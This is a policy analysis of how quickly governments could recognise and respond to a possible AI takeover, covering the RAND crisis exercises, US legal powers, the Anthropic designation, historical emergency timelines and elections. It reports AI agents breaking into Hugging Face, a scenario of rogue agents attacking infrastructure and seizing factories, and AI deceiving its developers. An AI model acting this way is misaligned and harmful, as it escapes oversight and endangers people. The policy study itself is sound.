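According to IFP, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally.

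### Deciding: the RAND exercises

Once officials know about a danger, they have to agree on a response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a "Day After AGI" exercise that RAND held in 2025. Each lasted two hours and needed no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. About a third of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

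In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted vehicles, robots, water and power. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

The players' preferred response in the first turn depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They couldn't prepare for a confrontation with China and work closely with it at the same time. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

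By the second turn, all four groups wanted to cooperate with China and attack the AI, but they didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also lacked much of what they needed for a more careful response:

- They had no detailed list of what to unplug first, so they fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors.
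- They doubted that the government could shut down selected machines, many of which belong to private companies or come from abroad.
- They wanted an existing back channel to Beijing for discussing a rogue AI.
- One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would use to coordinate a response.

The exercise is better evidence of what officials lack than of how fast they would decide. The organisers identified the culprit after a week, but real investigators might need much longer, and a week of blaming China could make cooperation very difficult. The scenario also begins after people have lost control of the agents, when AI may already be able to take over. However, a government could prepare most of what officials lacked years earlier, without believing that a takeover was likely.

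In another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when an incident becomes an emergency. Governments and companies do not agree on which abilities could lead to loss of control or what the best warning signs are. Detection relies mainly on developers, and ordinary computer security may not contain an AI that has already gained substantial resources. Somani and colleagues recommend shared criteria, mandatory reporting, regular drills, and containment measures that developers can use quickly.

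### Slowing research at set thresholds

IFP's version of pacing would settle some of these questions in advance. CAISI would work with companies and outside experts to specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and at what level. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would consider encouraging it to move staff and computing power to other work, such as making automated research safer, strengthening society's defences, or bringing existing AI to more users.

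IFP does not think automation justifies such a step yet. It also expects that AI could still improve much faster under pacing than it does today, which makes the plan easier for companies and politicians to accept than a halt. The main benefit would be arguing about thresholds before the emergency.

But crossing a threshold would only start a discussion, so officials would still need time to decide. The plan also relies on incentives, and a company that expected to build superintelligence within months might turn down almost any subsidy. IFP asks how much time policymakers would have to choose a response if progress stayed exponential, but gives no figure. In a six-month takeoff, the thresholds would save little time unless officials had already agreed how to respond when a company crossed one.

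### What a president can order under existing law

The next stage is finding or creating the legal authority to act. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo, concludes that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation. It also lists existing powers that could provide some oversight, with the Defense Production Act, export controls and emergency economic powers among the most promising.

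Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the Act, passed in 1950, contains several powers of very different strength. The government can collect information from companies, a power Biden used to require them to report on their training runs. It can move its own orders to the front of the queue, which it does routinely. It can also force companies to accept contracts. Finally, it can control how companies distribute materials, services and facilities, a power it used to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War but has barely used since.

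A president could probably restore Biden's reporting duties quickly. Halting a training run would be harder, because the act's powers are mostly for getting companies to supply things. The government might try to claim a data centre's capacity for defence work, leaving none for the training run, but no court has ruled on anything like that. Rozenshtein expects a company facing a formal order to comply under protest and ask a court to block the order, which a judge can sometimes do within days. Congress had extended the act only to September 2026, so a president relying on it needs Congress to keep renewing it.

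The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. It could help cut off foreign customers or investors. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubt that courts would let a president use it to make American companies submit their models for review. The Supreme Court has struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which relied on the same act. Ball and Frazier also think the Defense Production Act is an unlikely basis for mandatory review, and propose voluntary tests in the two or three weeks before release.

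Export controls have been the quickest tool. The Trump administration imposed them on Anthropic's models on 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 followed two weeks later, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center, a frequent critic of Trump, argues that this amounts to licensing without a law from Congress.

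The threat of export controls can therefore achieve in days what Ball and Frazier thought a president could not openly require. But these controls only restrict who may receive a model and don't cover how its developer uses it internally.

### The Anthropic designation

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that the executive can act quickly, while courts take much longer to settle whether it was allowed to. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic would not allow the military to use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to the legal site Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped that threat by Friday. It chose instead to ban Anthropic across the government and label it a supply-chain risk, a supplier whose products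 could endanger government systems.

Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association that opposes the designation, describes the conflicting rulings. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation under the first law was unconstitutional retaliation, based on an "empty invocation of national security". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one.

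The majority of the appeals judges held that a supply-chain risk does not require bad intent, and that the Pentagon had enough evidence to think Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson disagreed about intent, writing in her dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

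On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Hegseth went from threat to formal determination in a week. The first of the two rulings came 177 days after the determination, and the conflicting one came 206 days after the determination. A six-month window would have been almost over before either court ruled, so in a short window the president's reading of the law could prevail unless a judge quickly suspended the order. That would help a president who wanted to punish a critic or seize a company as much as one trying to stop a dangerous project.

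The designation was also much weaker than the measures a government would need to prevent a takeover. It restricted Claude's use in government work, but Anthropic continued to train and release new models.

### What needs Congress or a treaty

A president needs Congress to approve CAISI's larger budget, and almost certainly to create compulsory licences or a lasting system of mandatory tests. Congress could also make an emergency order more secure. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress may need to give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule him. Passing such a law in advance could shorten the authorising stage from months to days.

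Ordinary legislation takes much longer. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, was still a bill when IFP discussed it more than a year later.

A treaty with China would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can sign an executive agreement without the Senate, which is faster, but the next president can usually abandon it. Either would also have to wait for verification equipment, unless both countries began by switching off data centres and sending inspectors to confirm they were off.

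### How long earlier responses took

Governments have sometimes acted much faster than usual. The table measures the Manhattan Project from Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, the bank rescue from the collapse of Lehman Brothers, Operation Warp Speed from the publication of the coronavirus genome, and the Montreal Protocol from the discovery of the ozone hole.

| Response | Warning to decision | Decision to first result | Total |
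|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 36 months | 35 months (first bomb test) | 71 months |
| 2008 bank rescue | 18 days | 25 days (first money to banks) | 43 days |
| Operation Warp Speed | 4 months | 7 months (first authorised vaccine) | 11 months |
| Montreal Protocol | 28 months | 22 months (first limits) | 50 months |

In a letter to President Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939, Einstein warned that uranium might be used to build an extremely powerful new bomb. Roosevelt learned of the letter on 11 October, and a committee met ten days later, but its first grant was only $6,000. Roosevelt approved a serious effort in October 1941, after British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible, and the Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942. The first test took place on 16 July 1945.

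The scientists' warning to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb is the closest parallel to an expert warning about AI, because the scientists were describing something nobody had built. Roosevelt listened, but he still took three years to start the Manhattan Project. Halting AI would take less engineering than inventing a weapon but would meet far more opposition, because a government would have to stop companies that already own the computers.

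The 2008 bank rescue shows how fast Congress can act. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September. The House rejected the rescue bill on 29 September, share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version on 3 October. The Treasury put its first money into banks on 28 October. Its officials had drafted an emergency plan in April, five months before Lehman failed.

An AI emergency could frighten Congress just as much, but perhaps not as early. Every legislator could see from falling share prices that something was wrong, while a misaligned AI might give no sign until it was ready to act. Putting money into banks is also much easier than inspecting data centres.

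Operation Warp Speed is the better guide to building something quickly. The US government announced it on 15 May 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December. The government paid to manufacture vaccines before trials had shown that they worked. It could likewise order several designs of monitoring devices for data centres at once, accepting that some would fail. But vaccine makers wanted to succeed and could draw on years of earlier research, whereas AI companies might have little enthusiasm for devices meant to restrict them.

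The Montreal Protocol resembles an AI treaty in that a few large companies made most of the dangerous product. Scientists reported the ozone hole in May 1985, governments signed the treaty in September 1987, and the first limits took effect in July 1989, 15 years after chemists first warned about the danger. The Protocol had three advantages that an AI treaty would lack. Ozone loss was gradual enough for a late treaty to work, substitutes were within reach, and no country expected ozone-depleting chemicals to give it military dominance.

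All four responses also produced something. Governments ignored many other warnings, so these times probably understate how long governments usually take to act.

### The Accord's timetable

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is the nearest thing to a current test. The administration's AI task force had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The first deadlines emerged on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

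- By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors 93 days after the signing and minimum standards after 124 days. That is quicker than Warp Speed, but the companies are agreeing to much less. The standards are internal, the commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If an audit took six months, the first findings would arrive in the middle of 2027. The government and the companies also took 65 days to set the dates, which would be more than a third of a six-month window.

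### Which actions fit into the window

The times below are rough estimates, counted from recognition, and assume little preparation. The emergency order and the monitoring system are the examples used earlier. The estimate for the reporting law allows three months for an alarmed Congress to pass it and six months for agencies and companies to put it into practice. The estimate for expanding CAISI allows three months to obtain the money and a year to hire and vet staff. The treaty estimate allows a year for talks, six months for Senate approval, which is how long the Senate took to approve the Montreal Protocol, and 18 months to build the inspection system.

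Preparation would change some of the answers. For example, if Congress had already passed the reporting law, the remaining work would just fit into six months.

| Action | Legal basis | Time needed | Fits 6 months? | Fits 12 months? | Fits 24 months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a model's release | Export controls | Under 1 month | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order companies to halt large training runs | Defense Production Act, untested for this | 5 months | Yes, unless a court blocks it | Yes, unless a court blocks it | Yes, unless a court blocks it |
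| Require reports on internal models | New law for a lasting system | 9 months | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expand CAISI to 184 staff | Money from Congress | 15 months | No | No | Yes |
| Monitor large data centres | Probably a new law | 21 months | No | No | Yes |
| Bring a verified treaty with China into operation | Senate consent and China's agreement | 36 months | No | No | No |

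## How the people in government change the length of the window

Who holds office partly determines how soon a government recognises advanced AI and how quickly it then acts. Suppose AI causes an alarming incident every four months. A president who already worries about AI might be convinced after one incident, while a president who sees AI mainly as a race to win might need three. The window would then start eight months later under the second president, even with the same AI and the same agencies.

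### Who briefs the president

President Trump's advisers disagree about AI. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff at the time, worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including voluntary reviews of new models. David Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, worried that a slowdown or new rules would reduce competition among frontier companies. An adviser who brought Trump an alarming test result could therefore describe it as a reason for oversight or as an excuse to protect the leading companies, depending on which side the adviser was on.

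In October Trump named four officials to lead a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force: Michael, director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson and the government's personnel chief, Scott Kupor. The task force has no legal authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can advise but not give orders. It has 120 days, until about February 2027, to do its work. Kupor told Axios that fixed rules could have unintended consequences, and that everyone in the administration agrees "we need to win".

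Clayton, who is both intelligence director and Trump's AI czar, may have the most influence on how soon the government recognises advanced AI. An intelligence director sees secret assessments and can take a warning straight to the president. But nobody knows yet whether the arrangement will work that way, and secrecy could also keep the warning from Congress.

Officials' ties to AI companies could speed up or delay recognition of advanced AI. An official with friends in the industry may hear about a leap in ability before any formal report, but may also share the industry's dislike of rules. *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures* (Haven, 2026) argues that legislators of both parties have long given in to the industry's money and access, and to its warnings that regulation would hurt the economy and national security. Haven's argument is about what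 legislators do about technology, so it is conjecture that such ties also make officials slower to believe in a danger.

### What survived the change from Biden to Trump

Ben Buchanan, who had expected AGI soon, left the White House when the administration changed in January 2025. The change also ended the reporting duties that Biden had imposed on AI companies. One participant in the thread *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* thought the new administration was breaking continuity on purpose, but this is only an opinion about its motives.

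The government's testing centre survived the change from Biden to Trump under new names. Biden founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and Trump's administration has renamed it twice, first as CAISI and then as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Companies had voluntarily agreed under Biden to share details of their models with the centre, and this cooperation continued under Trump. By October 2026 the Commerce Department, which houses the centre, had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Trump administration therefore already had a testing office when hacking alarmed it in 2026.

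But the centre has lost people and independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that the centre hired a director in April who was fired within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The centre has had only an acting head since then, and it has stopped publishing its findings. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

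Critics fear that this will politicise the centre's work, while others hope it will bring more attention and money. With closer contact, a warning could reach the president sooner. But a finding that stays inside the White House cannot convince Congress, and the next administration may never see it.

A government can also lose knowledge of AI without an election, when the staff who have it leave their jobs. Sriram Krishnan, who helped shape Trump's AI action plan, left the White House at the end of June to start an outside institution on AI policy (Constantin 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). Wiles had coordinated the administration's AI policy for eight months before she stopped being chief of staff. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes the gap the staff changes left.

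Two of the emergency programmes described earlier did survive a change of party. Obama's administration continued the bank rescue that began under Bush, and Biden's kept buying the vaccines that Trump's had ordered. In both cases the new president could see the emergency when he took office. A new administration would more easily lose its predecessor's fear of an AI takeover, because that fear might rest on forecasts and secret tests that only the departing officials had studied.

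### What a Democratic Congress is likely to do

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control on 3 January 2027. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that they will have 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects a strong AI bill to pass in the first few months of 2027. It would go further than the FRONTIER Act, setting tough safety standards and requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 55 Democrats would need five Republicans to join them.

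The larger obstacle is Trump, who can veto any bill (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, and by WilmerHale's count Democrats would need 34 more votes in the House and 12 more in the Senate. Even a convinced Congress would therefore struggle to act if the president were not convinced.

Hashim thinks the defeat might make Trump more willing to sign, because Trump hates losing and may replace the advisers he blames for it. Hashim also expects AI companies to soften their opposition, since they have to deal with the new Congress and may face a Democratic president after 2028. The companies' motive seems a more reliable basis for prediction than a guess about Trump's mood. But Haven expects the industry to spend heavily on winning Democrats back.

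Congress can investigate without the president's signature. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) says that incoming committee chairs can already send letters, and that subpoenas are likely early in 2027. Subpoenas would help the government recognise advanced AI most if they required AI companies to disclose how much of their research their own models now do. That disclosure could alarm legislators well before any public release.

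Enforcing a subpoena is harder. Congress can refer a refusal to the Justice Department for prosecution, but Arnold & Porter's *The Midterm Elections Are Coming* (2026) suggests that the department under Trump may be less likely to act on a Democratic chair's request. Committees can also sue, as Democrats did several times after winning the House in 2018. In the third quarter of 2026, the department said in a memo that some of a president's communications with private parties could be shielded from Congress, according to Morrison Foerster's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly* (2026). Republicans have also used subpoenas, often to seek companies' communications with the Biden administration.

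So far, legislators have mostly promised to investigate subjects other than losing control of AI. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) sorts their plans under ten headings, including chips, data centres and surveillance, but none is specifically about loss of control. The latest entries concern Nvidia, which reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November while Congress was still asking whether the company had complied with export controls. Republicans such as Senator John Curtis also demanded to know which officials had advised Nvidia's board. The law firm WilmerHale expects questions about how companies test models before release and monitor them afterwards, which could lead legislators to consider loss of control.

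The investigations could also backfire. Quinn Emanuel's *Congressional Investigations After the Midterms* (2026) predicts that both parties will use them to shape public opinion before the 2028 presidential election. If fear of AI takeover became one party's cause, the other party's officials would have a reason to dismiss it. There is little sign of this yet, since majorities of voters in both parties think AI is developing too fast.

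### Three recognition dates on the American calendar

The United States elects its next president on 7 November 2028, and that president takes office on 20 January 2029. The constitution bars Trump from winning a third term, so someone else will take office even if his party wins. The table assumes that AI would become able to take over in January 2030 if governments did nothing, and that the White House becomes convinced at the start of the month shown.

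| White House convinced | President | Five-month order ready | 21-month monitoring system ready | Monitoring system compared with January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Trump, with nearly two years left | August 2027 | December 2028 | 13 months early |
| August 2028 | Trump, in the middle of the campaign | January 2029 | May 2030 | 4 months late |
| March 2029 | The successor, six weeks into the job | August 2029 | December 2030 | 11 months late |

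**March 2027.** Trump would have time to complete both measures, but the monitoring system would probably need a law. Democrats might agree with him about the danger and still hesitate to give new powers to a president they were investigating. The system would be ready only seven weeks before the handover, so any longer delay would leave his successor to finish it.

**August 2028.** The emergency order would be ready just before Trump left office, and his successor could cancel it as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's. By the handover, the government would have worked on the monitoring system for about five and a half months. If the new president took six months to be convinced and then resumed the work, the system would be ready in November 2030 instead of May 2030. If the new administration started over after those six months, the system would be ready in April 2031.

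With this second date, unlike the others, the next president could take office already convinced, because intelligence officials could brief both nominees on AI that autumn. They have customarily briefed the main presidential candidates since 1952.

In March 2029, the new president would have nearly four years left in office and perhaps a fresh mandate, but few staff. An incoming administration has to fill about 4,000 posts, more than 1,000 of which need the Senate's approval. A hostile Senate could leave important ones empty for months. Of the measures in the table, only the emergency order would be ready within the ten months before AI could take over.

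These results depend heavily on the assumption that AI becomes able to take over in January 2030. If that happened a year later, the monitoring system would be ready in time for all three dates, though with only a month to spare for the last one, and only if nobody had to start again.

### A committee on AGI and faster hiring

Marsh's 2025 proposals would put more people who understand AGI in positions where one election would not remove them all. The main proposal is a joint select committee, a small group of the best-informed members of both houses. It would have up to two years to investigate what AI companies are doing and whether an intelligence explosion is possible. It could subpoena company leaders and hear confidential evidence, and would have its own specialist staff. Marsh argues that the existing committees are too large and overburdened for this, and that AGI overlaps with the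 work of all of them.

The two houses could create such a committee by a resolution that does not need the president's signature. But a two-year committee set up in early 2027 would end just as the new president arrived. Running it until the middle of 2029 would let its members brief the new administration. Including Republicans would also help, because a Republican president might ignore a warning that came only from Democrats.

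The midterms slightly weaken Marsh's argument that Congress has more continuity than the executive, since every committee will get a chair from the other party in January. But some incoming chairs, including Robert Garcia of the House oversight committee, have already been the senior Democrats on their committees, so they will start with some experience.

Marsh wants the executive branch to use hiring powers that already exist. Agencies can appoint experts directly or borrow them from universities and non-profits. The government could also set up a reserve of AI specialists to call on in an emergency. Marsh would send the new people mainly to the White House and the Commerce Department, and let them work across agencies.

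Marsh also warns of several ways this could fail:

- Government salaries are low compared with what AI experts can earn elsewhere.
- An administration might hire only members of its own party, or people who agree exactly with its leaders about AI. It would then hear little that could change its mind.
- Managers who know little about AI, and layers of supervision, would put off people used to working independently.
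- Some of those who present themselves as experts on AI strategy do not believe superintelligence is possible. Others want to build it whether or not it is safe, or mainly want power.

Hiring for loyalty would do the most harm to a government's ability to recognise advanced AI, and either party could do it. An adviser who got the job by agreeing with the president would find it hard to say that the president is wrong. As a remedy, Marsh proposes recruiting from industry, universities and non-profits at the same time, and borrowing people whose home organisations pay most of their salaries. Borrowing people solves the problem of pay, but their home organisations may expect something in return.

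### Would the government build advanced AI itself?

Whoever is in office when AI can speed up its own development will also influence who builds it. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop in 2025 with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They considered AIR-10, the organisers' name for the first AI system that makes leading researchers' work on algorithms and new model designs ten times as fast. In principle, judges could test for this by comparing one week of a team's work with the system to ten weeks of another team's work without any AI made after 2022.

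The participants assumed that someone in the United States would build AIR-10 by the end of 2035. On average, they gave a 34% chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire it. A project counted only if the government decided when to start and stop development and received the finished system to use as it wished. Their 90% confidence intervals ran, on average, from 11% to 61%. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%.

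They thought the most likely form was a government-led consortium of several laboratories, at 14%, followed by a contract with one company, at 9%. They put the chance of the government taking over a company mid-project at only 4%. If a government-led project succeeded, they gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it. Together, the two estimates imply about a 16% chance that a project under military or intelligence control produces AIR-10.

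Four participants doubted that a slow-moving government would have a plan ready if AIR-10 came within several years. One thought officials might not find the system striking, because it would mainly be good at AI research. Others expected the government to acquire such a system only after a company had built it. The 34% figure excludes this case, so the chance that the state ends up controlling such a system is higher.

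The participants also named the 2028 and 2032 elections as a source of uncertainty. A government that believed strongly in private enterprise would be less likely to lead a project, but fear of China could change that. The participants saw data on 35 past American innovations, which suggested a 59% chance with five categories of technology weighted equally. Most raised their estimates a little in response, and the discussion afterwards changed few minds. The estimates are weak evidence because they come from only eleven people, who made them before the government began intervening in model releases in 2026.

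### What governments might be like in 2027, 2035 and 2045

If AGI comes later, more will have changed about governments than their leaders. Forethought's rough research note *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research.

| AI research automated by the end of | Presidential elections before then | What governments would probably be like |
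|---|---|---|
| 2027 | None | Limited use of AI, no major American spending on safety research, no binding international agreement |
| 2035 | 2028 and 2032 | A decade's experience with AI, and better able to adopt new systems |
| 2045 | Five, from 2028 to 2044 | AI deeply integrated into society for some time |

Forethought also expects takeoff to be slower if it starts later. Governments would then have more warning, and might be able to use controlled AIs to help them understand the situation and plan a response. They would also have had longer to learn about the risk of takeover and spend money on reducing it.

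On the 2027 timeline, persuading Trump and a few advisers matters far more than reforming an agency, because the people now in office will face the decision. By 2035 most of them will have left office, so training civil servants and building institutions should matter more. This is conjecture. More years of experience could also bring more misinformation and rivalry between great powers.

### China's continuous leadership

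Forethought expects China to matter more the later AGI arrives. It thinks the United States is very likely to develop AGI first if it arrives in 2027, but that the two countries would be about equally likely to be ahead by 2045. How China's leaders learn about the danger could therefore matter as much as how American presidents learn about it.

China has no fixed date when its leader must leave office, as the United States does in January 2029. Xi Jinping has led the Communist Party since 2012, and in 2018 China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency. If Xi became convinced of the danger in 2027 and stayed in power, nobody would have to convince a successor two years later. He could also act without worrying about a legislature controlled by an opposition party. But the officials under him could still change. He removed both his foreign minister and his defence minister in 2023.

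Limits on dissent could delay Xi becoming convinced. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new virus. A researcher who saw an AI system deceive its developers might hesitate to report it for fear of similar treatment, especially if the system belonged to a company the state favoured. The Qiushi essay may make reporting easier, since the party's own journal has now published a warning about AI escaping human control.

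A government can also change course suddenly while the same leaders stay in power. During the Covid pandemic, China kept its strict controls for almost three years, then dropped most of them within weeks in December 2022, after protests in several cities. These events are well documented, but applying them to AI is conjecture. Outsiders know little about who briefs Xi on AI or what he believes, and a pandemic is much more visible than a misaligned model inside a data centre.

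American officials can also be afraid to speak. The former officials who described the testing centre's new arrangement insisted on anonymity to protect staff who still work there. But the Associated Press could publish their account, and Congress had already begun asking why the centre's reports had stopped. People in Washington have more ways to learn bad news than people in Beijing, even when the White House would rather not hear it.

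A deal between the United States and China would have to last through a change of American president. If Trump and Xi reached one in 2028, Xi would have to guess whether the next president would keep it, and might delay his own concessions until he knew who had won the election.
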